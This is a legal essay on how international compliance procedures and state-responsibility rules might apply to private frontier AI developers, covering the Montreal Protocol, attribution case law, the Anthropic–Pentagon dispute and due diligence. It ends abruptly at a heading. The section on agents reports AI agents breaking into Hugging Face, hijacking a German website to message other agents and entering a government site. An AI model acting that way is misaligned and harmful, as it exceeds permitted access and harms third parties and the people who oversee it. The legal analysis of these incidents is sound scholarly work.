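# State responsibility for private AI developers under international compliance procedures

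## How treaty compliance committees work and what differs with AI developers

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes to others. Its rules and the agreements between governments apply to states, but the most capable general-purpose AI models come from a few private companies, called frontier developers here. If states one day agree on safety limits for those models, the first violation will probably occur inside a company that did not sign the agreement. Other governments will then want to know what the company's home state, which they expect to control it, is responsible for.

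A version of this problem has arisen under environmental treaties for more than thirty years. A chemical plant does the damage, but the treaty binds only the state, so a committee questions the state. Lawyers call this a non-compliance procedure, a treaty's own process for examining any failure to meet its requirements, whoever caused it, and agreeing on a response. The classic example is the procedure under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

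### Parties, breaches and findings

A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and is therefore bound by it. (The European Union and a few similar bodies can also be parties.) *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, a scholarly chapter on compliance committees, attributes their authority largely to a general consent that states give once and that then covers a long series of later decisions. A company cannot give that consent. It can advise or lobby a delegation, and the whole treaty may be about its products, but its own duties come from national law. Investment treaties are among the exceptions, because they let companies bring claims against states, but none of the environmental procedures discussed here makes a company a party.

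A breach of international law is a legal wrong by the state. When a company caused the damage, whoever alleges a breach usually has to show either attribution or a failure of due diligence. Attribution means that the law treats the company's conduct as the state's own. Due diligence means taking the precautions a responsible government would take against harm caused by others. A state in breach must end the breach and make reparation for the injury. If it denies the breach, a court or tribunal can rule on it, provided the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

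To make a finding of non-compliance, a committee compares what a party did with what the treaty requires, reports any gap, and suggests how to address it. No one has to prove injury or pay compensation. The same chapter calls these procedures "quasi-legal" because, with one possible exception, they do not end in formally binding decisions. It adds that parties often fall short because they lack the capacity to carry out the treaty, and much less often because they defy it, which explains why the procedures are mild.

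If a treaty caps a country's production of a chemical at 100 tonnes and the country's factories make 104, the committee can record the four-tonne excess without deciding who was at fault. A tribunal hearing a claim for damages would also have to consider injury, causation and any defences the state raised.

A compliance procedure and dispute settlement can run at the same time. The UN Environment Programme's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) for the Montreal Protocol applies "without prejudice" to the settlement of disputes under the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. States that go to dispute settlement must tell the other parties the result, and the parties may issue interim recommendations while the case is pending. A committee's finding is therefore not a judgment, and drafters of an AI agreement who want it to count as proof of breach would have to say so in the text.

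The Montreal procedure gives roles only to parties, groups of parties and international bodies. Even a company whose factory caused the case has only the right that paragraph 16 gives "any person", which is to ask for a copy of the committee's report without the confidential parts.

### A Montreal Protocol case from start to finish

A party can start a case about another party's compliance by writing to the Secretariat (the treaty's permanent staff) with its reservations and corroborating information. The Secretariat has two weeks to send a copy to the other party, which then has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it, and gets a reminder if it misses the deadline. The file goes to the Implementation Committee no later than six months after the original submission. An older version of the text, UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure*, had neither the reminder nor the six-month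 limit, which perhaps allowed a government to hold up its own case by not replying.

The Secretariat can also start the process. If its staff notice possible non-compliance while preparing their regular report, they may ask the party for an explanation. If the party does not answer within three months, or if administrative and diplomatic contacts fail to resolve the matter, the Secretariat includes it in the report and informs the committee.

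The last route is self-reporting. A party that has made its "best, bona fide efforts" and still cannot comply fully may explain why in writing. Parties have a reason to do so because help is the first item on the list of possible responses. Self-reporting also shows that a finding of non-compliance need not imply blame, since a government can try hard and still fail to comply.

No company, campaign group or individual can open a case. However, the committee may consider "any other information" about compliance that the Secretariat has received and chosen to forward, which could include a letter from an engineer at a chemical plant.

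The meeting of the parties, the assembly of all the treaty's members, elects ten parties to the committee for two years, taking geographical balance into account. Each member is a state that names a representative, so the committee is made up of governments rather than independent experts. It normally meets twice a year. It can request more information through the Secretariat, and it must identify the facts and possible causes of a case "as best it can", a task that was not in the older version of the procedure. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. It always aims for an "amicable solution". A party under examination may join the discussion even if it has no seat, but no party involved in a case, including a committee member, may help draft or adopt the recommendations.

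The committee can only make recommendations. The meeting of the parties decides, and it must receive the committee's report at least six weeks beforehand. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out the options. The meeting can offer assistance, including money, training, technology and help with collecting data. It can also issue a caution or suspend specific rights and privileges of the party under the Protocol, including those over production, consumption, trade, technology transfer and funding.

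Suspending a state's treaty rights is the measure that would affect companies. If a state loses a treaty right to trade in a chemical, its exporters lose the sales. But the pressure reaches them through their government, and only if membership gave that government valuable benefits. If an AI agreement conferred no such benefits, its members could respond to noncompliance only with assistance and cautions.

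The procedure is also slow. A contested case may take six months to reach the committee, the next committee meeting can be almost six months away, and the report must be out six weeks before the parties meet. The process can therefore take more than thirteen months even if every deadline is met. This delay is tolerable for ozone protection, but frontier AI developers release new flagship models several times in that period, so the model at issue might be out of service before anyone reaches a decision about it.

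Later climate treaties changed the pattern in opposite directions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had an Enforcement Branch that could suspend a state from emissions trading. Its findings may be the exception to the rule that findings are not binding. The committee under the Paris Agreement of 2015 is facilitative, meaning it helps parties return to compliance rather than punishing them. It makes decisions without needing the parties' approval and reports to them once a year.

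### A thousand emitters or four developers

People who doubt that treaty compliance procedures would suit AI often start by pointing out, correctly up to a point, that environmental treaties deal with countless factories, farms and cars, while only a few firms build frontier models.

If 1,000 equal emitters exactly fill a national cap of 100 units, each emits 0.1. If one of them doubles its output, the national total rises to 100.1, which is 0.1% over the cap. If four equal AI developers fill a cap of 100 on some measured quantity, such as computing power for training, each uses 25. If one of them doubles its use, the total rises to 125, which is 25% over the cap. In general, when n equal firms fill a cap and one multiplies its output by k, the country exceeds the cap by a fraction (k − 1)/n of the cap.

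The two countries differ just as much in how hard the damage is to repair. In the first, the government can get back to 100 by asking each of the other 999 emitters to cut about a tenth of one percent. In the second, each of the other three developers would have to give up a third of its computing power to make room for a rival that broke the rules. A government seems very unlikely to ask for that, or to get it if it did.

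The more important difference is what a committee can infer about the government. Suppose both countries report 125. In the country with 1,000 emitters, a single firm could have caused the excess only by multiplying its output 251 times, so national policy has probably failed broadly. In the country with four developers, the same figure may result from a single decision by one company's board, despite a decent law and a competent regulator. A committee used to the first situation will tend to blame the government for a bad total, but in the second it would first need to find out what happened inside the firm.

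A ministry with only four AI companies to watch can also hardly plead that it did not know where to look, since it can identify each company, visit it and read its reports. A sensible committee accepts that a ministry with 1,000 sites to watch will miss some, but that excuse is much weaker when there are only four. The ministry may still lack the expertise to understand what it sees, which is a real problem with frontier models.

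Concentration alone does not put an industry beyond the reach of a state-facing committee. The ozone case somewhat weakens the doubters' contrast, because ozone-depleting chemicals also came from relatively few producers, even though their use in refrigeration, foam and spray cans was widespread. The Montreal Protocol controls production as well as consumption, yet its parties chose a procedure in which governments answer to governments. Emitters also vary in size, and one large power station can matter more to a national total than thousands of small boilers.

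The cases differ more sharply in the kind of rule. When a treaty limits a party's total in tonnes, an excess tonne from one plant is as bad as an excess tonne from another, and a party that overshoots in one year can undershoot in the next. Many of the safety rules proposed for AI do not allow this kind of offsetting. A company either keeps or breaks a rule such as "test the model before deployment", and three developers that test carefully do not make up for a fourth that does not test at all. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), later restraint cannot undo the release.

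Under a rule of that kind, the number of firms also affects how much a committee can learn from violations. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of breaking the rule in any year, a country with 1,000 firms should expect about 50 violations a year. A committee can learn something about the quality of supervision from changes in that figure. A country with four firms should expect one violation every five years, with about an 18.5% chance of at least one in a given year. The committee might see nothing for four years and then face a single grave case. It could learn very little from the years without violations, since a careless but lucky regulator would have the same clean record as an excellent one.

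The 5% figure is hypothetical, and the conclusion does not depend on it: a committee for AI could not rely on national totals as the ozone committee can, and would need to examine individual events. The Montreal procedure offers written questions and visits by invitation, which are modest tools for that.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

No treaty sets binding safety limits on frontier developers. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He told the Security Council that companies must be accountable too, and named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust because their makers were held accountable for them.

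The closest thing to a founding text is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026. The version on the Finnish president's website (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) lists as signatories the leaders of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. A day later there were 21 countries plus the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The first list did not include France, the United Kingdom, the United States or China. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) identified the absence of the United States and China as the main doubt about the effort.

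The Call's signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Call is a political statement and binds none of its signatories, although "mandatory" testing does imply a law somewhere. News agencies took it as a demand for binding measures, as in AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Call also leaves open who would examine a government whose companies skipped the tests.

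Two days after its publication, France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers there to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open AI models) spoke as guests, which did not make their companies answerable to the Council. They asked for more international mechanisms than some of the governments present did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems that would let states verify one another's commitments, and OpenAI's Sam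 Altman proposed common standards and fast reporting of incidents.

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that the country would watch the technology closely and meant to keep its lead safely and responsibly. In the Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that fast progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." This position rejects outside control but leaves room for talks between governments and for American rules on American companies.

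The opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as isolated in this stance. That is fair for ground rules in general, but Russia partly agreed with Washington on who should decide on controls. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's delegate also wanted each state to decide on controls nationally, and wanted any dialogue to remain intergovernmental and based on consensus.

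China took nearly the opposite position on the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, backed the organisation as the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus soon. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, attacked exclusive technological blocs, and invited states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. These points come from *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) by Xinhua, a state agency whose reports are a good guide to the message Beijing wants to send. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. Fu supported a framework but, as these outlets report his remarks, did not go as far as consenting to a committee that would question Beijing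 about a Chinese laboratory.

The positions of the United States and China matter more to anyone drafting an agreement than the 21 signatures, because the companies that build the leading models are based in those two countries. Under rules like Montreal's, a committee can examine only parties. If the signatories of the Call turned it into a treaty with such a committee, the committee could not open a case about the supervision of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States, or of Moonshot or Alibaba in China.

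After a summit in Washington in late September, China and the US announced a more limited, bilateral channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI scheduled for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Such a channel lets one government ask another what a company's system has done, but it does not require the other to answer within three months or bring in eight more governments to judge the reply.

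## When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Under international law, a private company's conduct, including what its AI model does abroad, usually does not count as the conduct of a state. The exceptions come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts use them as the standard statement of the rules. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, has accepted the most important rules on attributing conduct to a state as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

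Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong only if the conduct counts as the state's and breaks an obligation that the state owes. A company's model could do enormous damage with the state's full involvement, and the state would still have committed no wrong if no rule of international law forbade the conduct.

### The four routes from a company to a state

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state. Parliaments, ministries, armies, courts and city councils are all organs, and a state cannot avoid responsibility for what one of them does by arguing that it is independent of the current government. Domestic law usually determines which bodies are organs, and an AI developer set up under ordinary company law is not one.

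Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise public authority. The Commission's examples include airlines that carry out immigration checks and private security firms that guard prisons. A firm's conduct counts as the state's only while the firm is exercising that authority, so the state answers for how the guards treat prisoners but not for how the security firm pays its suppliers. If a statute let one AI developer certify the safety of other developers' models, its certificates would be acts of the state, but its own training runs would not.

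Under Article 7, the conduct of state organs and empowered bodies counts as the state's own even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in their official capacity. No equivalent rule covers private companies that merely follow a government's instructions, and this gap matters for AI agents.

Article 8 is the rule most likely to apply to a private developer. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Instructions, direction or control alone is enough. The quoted words are the hardest requirement to meet, because they require a link between the state and the particular act, not just a general link between the state and the company.

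Article 11 retroactively attributes private conduct to the state if, and to the extent that, the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own.

Apart from a few rules for situations such as civil war, these are the only grounds for treating a company's conduct as the state's own. A company's nationality, headquarters, taxes and operating licence do not make its conduct the state's. States can agree on stricter rules for a particular field, as they did for private space activities in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but they have not done so for AI.

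### How much control is enough

The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the ICJ decided in 1986. The United States financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped choose targets and plan operations. The Court accepted most of this but held that the contras' abuses against civilians were not attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, because it had unlawfully intervened by arming and training the contras, and people acting on its instructions had mined Nicaraguan harbours.

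The Court applied the same test in the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces, which depended heavily on money and supplies from Belgrade, had massacred thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The judges first considered whether those forces depended on Belgrade so completely that they were a state organ in all but name, and found that they did not. They then looked for instructions or effective control over the specific operations in which the killings occurred, and found that Bosnia had not proved either. (Serbia did breach its separate duty to prevent genocide, which is a matter of due diligence.)

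The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had meanwhile adopted a looser test. In the 1999 *Tadić* judgment, its appeals chamber had to decide whether the fighting in Bosnia was an international conflict, and held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to help organise or plan the group's military activity, not just pay and equip it, but did not need to direct each operation. The judges worried that states would otherwise escape responsibility by working through proxies. In 2007 the ICJ accepted that this test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but rejected it for state responsibility because it stretched the connection between the state and the act too far. Antonio Cassese, who had sat on the *Tadić* appeal, later replied that the stricter test had little support in the practice of states and courts.

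For most AI cases the two tests give the same answer, because governments do not currently plan developers' work closely. They would give different answers in a joint national programme. Suppose a private laboratory carries out twelve training runs in a year with public money, and officials help to plan the overall programme but specify only three of the runs in detail. If one of the other nine breaks a treaty, that run is probably the state's conduct under the overall control test, whereas under the effective control test it is the company's. The *Tadić* judges had armed groups with a chain of command in mind, so applying their overall control test to a company would extend it further, and drafters who want that result should write it into the agreement. Otherwise, the ICJ's effective control test is the safer assumption.

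The standard authority on adoption is the *Tehran Hostages* case of 1980. Militants overran the American embassy on 4 November 1979. The ICJ found no proof that they were acting for the Iranian state at that point, and congratulations from Iranian leaders did not change the character of the attack, although Iran was already in breach for failing to protect the embassy. On 17 November, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah and his property. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state through this official approval and the decision to continue the occupation and use it as leverage.

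### One forbidden training run, five kinds of developer

Suppose a treaty forbids its parties from conducting any training run above a certain amount of computing power until agreed safety tests are complete. A company carries out such a run without doing the tests. Whether the state has conducted a forbidden run depends on its relationship to the company, and specifically to that run.

If an independent laboratory carries out an untested run for its own reasons and with its own money, the run does not count as the state's conduct, whether the laboratory is in San Francisco or Beijing. General regulation, subsidies and tax breaks do not change this. If a regulator approved the run, the run would still be the company's conduct, but the approval would be an act of a state organ and could break a treaty that forbids governments to authorise such runs.

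Selling a finished model to a government ministry does little to make the model's development the state's conduct, because buying a product does not amount to directing how it was made. The ministry's later use of the model is the conduct of a state organ under Article 4. Development is more likely to be attributable to the state when the government commissions a model that does not yet exist. The contract may specify the model's abilities, training data and delivery date, and if it is detailed enough, it becomes an instruction to carry out a particular training run. A committee would need to read the contract to decide whether it does.

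Article 8 applies most plainly when a government has told a developer to carry out the run. The company can be wholly private and need not have been paid, but the instruction has to cover the conduct that broke the rule. A minister might ask for "the best possible cyber-defence model by June" and say nothing about tests. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private body does not generally take on the risk that the body will carry them out unlawfully, and what matters then is whether the unlawful part was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Skipping the tests looks incidental if testing takes four months and the minister allowed three, but it looks like the company's own decision if there was plenty of time and the company wanted to save money.

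State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's own. The Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it exercises public powers or the state uses its shares to bring about a particular result. The tribunal that heard American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution took the same approach to a state-owned company that had seized property, because no one had proved that the government used its ownership to order the seizure. Partial ownership is even weaker evidence. The US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Chinese state funds hold small stakes, some with board seats, in units of several internet companies. If a state representative on the board proposed the untested run and pushed it through, the vote would be important evidence, but the shareholding alone would not.

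Nationalisation can therefore lead to opposite results. If a government buys all of a laboratory's shares but leaves its management alone, the laboratory remains a separate company, and the untested run is probably not the state's conduct. If the government instead makes the laboratory a department of the defence ministry, it becomes a state organ, and everything it does in its official capacity is the state's conduct, including runs that the minister had prohibited. Governments thus have an obvious incentive to keep a national laboratory formally separate, even though the engineers, computers and danger might be the same either way. Lawyers can challenge that separation using the "complete dependence" test from *Bosnian Genocide*, under which a body with no real autonomy is an organ whatever domestic law calls it, but the test is hard to meet.

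Finally, a government may have had nothing to do with the run but take up the result afterwards, for example by buying the model, praising it as a national achievement and installing it in every ministry. Under *Tehran Hostages* this probably falls short of adoption, since using the product of an act is different from accepting the act as one's own. The case would change if the government learned of the run while it was still going on and ordered the company to continue without tests. The conduct would count as the state's own from that date, and the state would have a poor defence at least for what followed. A completed run would be harder to attribute to the state, because the government would have to say something close to "this was our run", which well-advised governments rarely do.

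Under Article 8, neither China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 nor the United States' Defense Production Act of 1950 makes a company's conduct the state's until an official uses the law to obtain a particular act. The Chinese law, which critics of Chinese technology companies often cite, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The United States has comparable powers, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to put its orders first.

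Communist Party committees inside Chinese companies make proof harder, because one person may be both a manager and a party secretary. If such a committee told engineers to skip the tests, China might say that the Party is not formally part of the state. That argument would probably fail, because under Article 4 a state cannot avoid responsibility through the way its own law classifies a body. Someone would still have to show that the committee gave the instruction in a public capacity and that it concerned this run. Court cases sometimes reveal American companies' contracts and emails but seldom Chinese ones, so there will often be less evidence about Chinese companies. This gap justifies asking China more questions, but not applying a lower test.

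### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A recent dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, on record because Anthropic sued, illustrates the difference between a state's power over a firm and its control of a particular act. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses".

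On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the formal designation followed in early March. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

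Two courts then reached different results under two statutes. In August the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the narrower law's definition of a supply-chain risk. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel exclusion under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority did not think the company needed to have a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive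 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still considered a rehearing likely but not certain.

None of these judges was deciding a question of international law, but the record is very useful for answering one. Anthropic refused the government's demands even though the government was an important customer, could shut the company out of a large market, and said that it could compel the company to work. A government with effective control over the terms on which a company supplies its model would not need to threaten the company to change them.

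The Pentagon's own case supports the same conclusion. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Claude was a risk because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, those restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the department could not be sure that it would perform as needed. The government therefore won by showing how much control Anthropic had over the model. If another state later claimed that Washington was responsible for how Anthropic trains Claude, American lawyers could quote the opinion in reply.

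Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition for a rehearing argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Even if Anthropic is right, such power would not satisfy Article 8. The contras probably depended on American money more than Anthropic depends on the Pentagon, and the ICJ still required proof that the United States controlled particular operations.

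The dispute does not show that Anthropic acts independently in all its government work. The company agreed to remove most of the other restrictions on military use, and it supplied dedicated models for national security users. If the Pentagon had specified a feature of those models and Anthropic had built it to order, it would be much easier to show that the company built that feature on the state's instructions. If Hegseth had carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic had supplied an unrestricted version under the order, it would also have acted on the state's instructions. Training its next commercial model would still have been the company's own conduct.

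Attribution is simpler once the military is using the model. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its terms on the Pentagon or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Press reports in the court record discussed Claude's role in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Whatever that role was, American forces carried out the operation, so their actions are conduct of the United States under Article 4. The designation and the presidential order are also US conduct, as are both judgments, because international law treats the two courts as organs of the same state even though they disagree.

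### When nobody at the company decided

So far a person has always made the decision, but AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no supervision, sometimes do things that nobody planned. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, lists several such incidents from this year. In July OpenAI agents compromised the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It later emerged that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic reported four incidents with an early version of Claude, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website.

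Article 8 applies to a "person or group of persons" acting on a state's instructions or under its control. Software is neither, so if an American company's agent breaks into a server, the break-in cannot be attributed directly to the United States under the article. A company is a legal person, so the act can be attributed to the state only through the company or a human user. The first step is to connect the act to the company by finding the people who trained the agent, gave it network access or failed to watch it. The second is to determine whether a state instructed or controlled what those people did.

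The Hugging Face incident is strongly connected to OpenAI because the agents were its own. Van Benthem treats this incident and the others as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, and does not suggest that a state was behind any of them. On those facts, the conduct can be attributed to the company but not to a state.

In other cases, even the agent's connection to the company will be doubtful. The agent may be running for a customer in a third country, or on weights that someone outside the company downloaded and altered. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to any one jurisdiction. Skipping the step of establishing the company's connection to the agent would hide that uncertainty and put the blame on the developer's home state by default.

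The outcome can also depend on who was operating the agent. Suppose that a ministry instructs a private developer to train an agent, and during training the agent attacks a foreign server. The training run is the state's conduct. Under the Commission's test, whether the attack is too would depend on whether it was incidental to the task. That is easy to argue if the ministry ordered a hacking agent trained on the live internet, and very hard if it ordered a translation tool. If the ministry had been running the agent itself, Article 7 would make it much harder for the state to plead that the agent went beyond its orders, at least in the view of lawyers who treat the agent's behaviour as the ministry's conduct.

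Some scholars see no special difficulty in attributing an AI system's actions to the state, because whatever the armed forces or a ministry do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, and an AI system is one more piece of equipment. Others reply that attribution requires a human act or omission. An operator who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and no means of understanding it, has arguably done very little. These scholars look instead to the earlier conduct of the commander who deployed the system, the official who set its limits or the buyer who never tested it. A more speculative suggestion is that a state could answer for a far more autonomous future system as though it were the state's agent under Article 8, perhaps with Article 7 covering disobedience.

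That last proposal would close gaps, but it treats the machine as something close to a legal person, which many lawyers find objectionable. It also conflicts with Article 8, which requires the state to have instructed or controlled the particular conduct, because no one instructs or controls an unplanned act. Looking for the earlier human decision seems the better approach for a compliance committee. The committee can then ask for a name, a date and a document. This approach works equally well when the decision-maker was an engineer at a private company, in which case the state is probably not responsible under these rules.

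Van Benthem raises a further difficulty, which remains even when conduct is clearly attributable to a state. A state's defensive AI system might, without the knowledge of anyone who deployed it, mount an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Few would doubt that the conduct of a military system operating under military orders is attributable to the state. The state could still argue that it broke no rule, because the duty to respect sovereignty requires intent and no human intended the interference. Whether the duty requires intent is unsettled, but the drafters of an AI agreement can avoid the question by defining the prohibited conduct so that intent is irrelevant.

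## When a state answers for failing to prevent a company's conduct

A state may have broken a duty of its own when one of its companies causes harm, even if the company's conduct cannot be attributed to it. Serbia broke such a duty by failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and Iran did so by leaving the American embassy unprotected. Other people did the harm in both cases, but each state was responsible for its own failure to act.

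The International Court of Justice applied this reasoning to companies in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Some governments had argued that emissions by private firms were not attributable to them. The Court answered that states must regulate private firms as a matter of due diligence, so the conduct to attribute is the state's own failure to regulate. That failure is easy to attribute because legislators, ministers and inspectors are state organs. The remaining question is what the duty required of them.

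A state's failure to prevent a company's act can last much longer than the act itself. An AI agent might break into a foreign hospital's computers in an afternoon, after a regulator has ignored reports about the developer's weak containment for eighteen months. The home state has to explain the regulator's inaction during those eighteen months.

Whether a state can be in breach without any harm occurring depends on the duty. In the climate opinion, the Court held that responsibility does not require damage and that damage matters only for reparation. In 2007, however, it had held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. An AI agreement should therefore state whether poor supervision counts as a shortfall even if no one is hurt.

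### From the Corfu Channel to the climate opinions

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had warned no one. The Court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

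The duty in *Corfu Channel* did not depend on who laid the mines, so it can cover a company as easily as a foreign navy. Control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there, but a victim state cannot investigate on foreign soil. The Court therefore let Britain rely more freely on inferences from the circumstances, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt. The same problem of proof will arise with AI. The duty is harder to apply to AI cases because it covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, and a government that has never asked its developers for information may know very little.

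In later cases, courts consider risk as well as knowledge. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had let a Finnish company build a pulp mill on the river that forms their border. The ICJ held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor operators, including private ones. It also held that a state has not exercised due diligence if it skips an environmental impact assessment of works liable to affect the river.

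Argentina proved that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate before authorising the mill, but not that the mill's pollution put Uruguay in breach, and the mill stayed open. Procedural failures are usually easier to prove than careless supervision, and a committee that reviews AI developers can expect the same.

The International Law Commission, which drafted the rules on attribution, also completed the Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm in 2001. Article 3 requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. According to the Commission's commentary, the state must make its best possible efforts but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The Articles apply to hazardous activities on a state's territory whether a ministry or a company carries them out.

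The Articles also count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk that states must address, and many people describe the danger from frontier AI in those terms. But the Articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". If an AI agent sabotaged a dam, lawyers could argue about whether the flood was a physical consequence of training or running the model. The theft of a database would almost certainly not be covered. States have also never turned the Articles into a treaty.

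In May 2024, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change at the request of a commission of small island states (ITLOS, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). In the tribunal's view, each state needs a national system with laws, procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must monitor that system to make sure it works. The tribunal called the standard "stringent" for greenhouse gases because the harm may be serious and irreversible. However, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment*, the judges thought it unreasonable to hold a state accountable for private pollution if the state had acted with due diligence towards the polluters.

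EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the tribunal confined its 2024 opinion to "primary obligations", meaning what states must do in the first place. The opinion therefore does not cover what a state owes after a breach.

The ICJ went further in 2025 and also addressed the consequences. It adopted the tribunal's account of a national system and listed the other elements of due diligence: scientific information, international standards, the state's capabilities, precaution, risk assessment, and notifying other states. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, a largely favourable assessment, Foster (2025) reads the Court as requiring states to do their utmost under both treaty and customary law.

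Some treaty duties are obligations of result that only require a state to adopt policies. The Court also held that a state does not meet such a duty by adopting a policy as a formality, because the policy must be capable of achieving the required goal. A state that enacted an AI safety statute but gave no agency the power to apply it would have trouble showing that it had met either an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct.

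To get compensation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and its injury. This is difficult in climate claims because everyone emits the same gases. An attack by one company's AI agent would often be easier to trace, at least to the company. But the injured state would still have to connect the damage to the regulator's failure, and the home state would argue that the agent would have escaped anyway.

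### The 2011 seabed opinion

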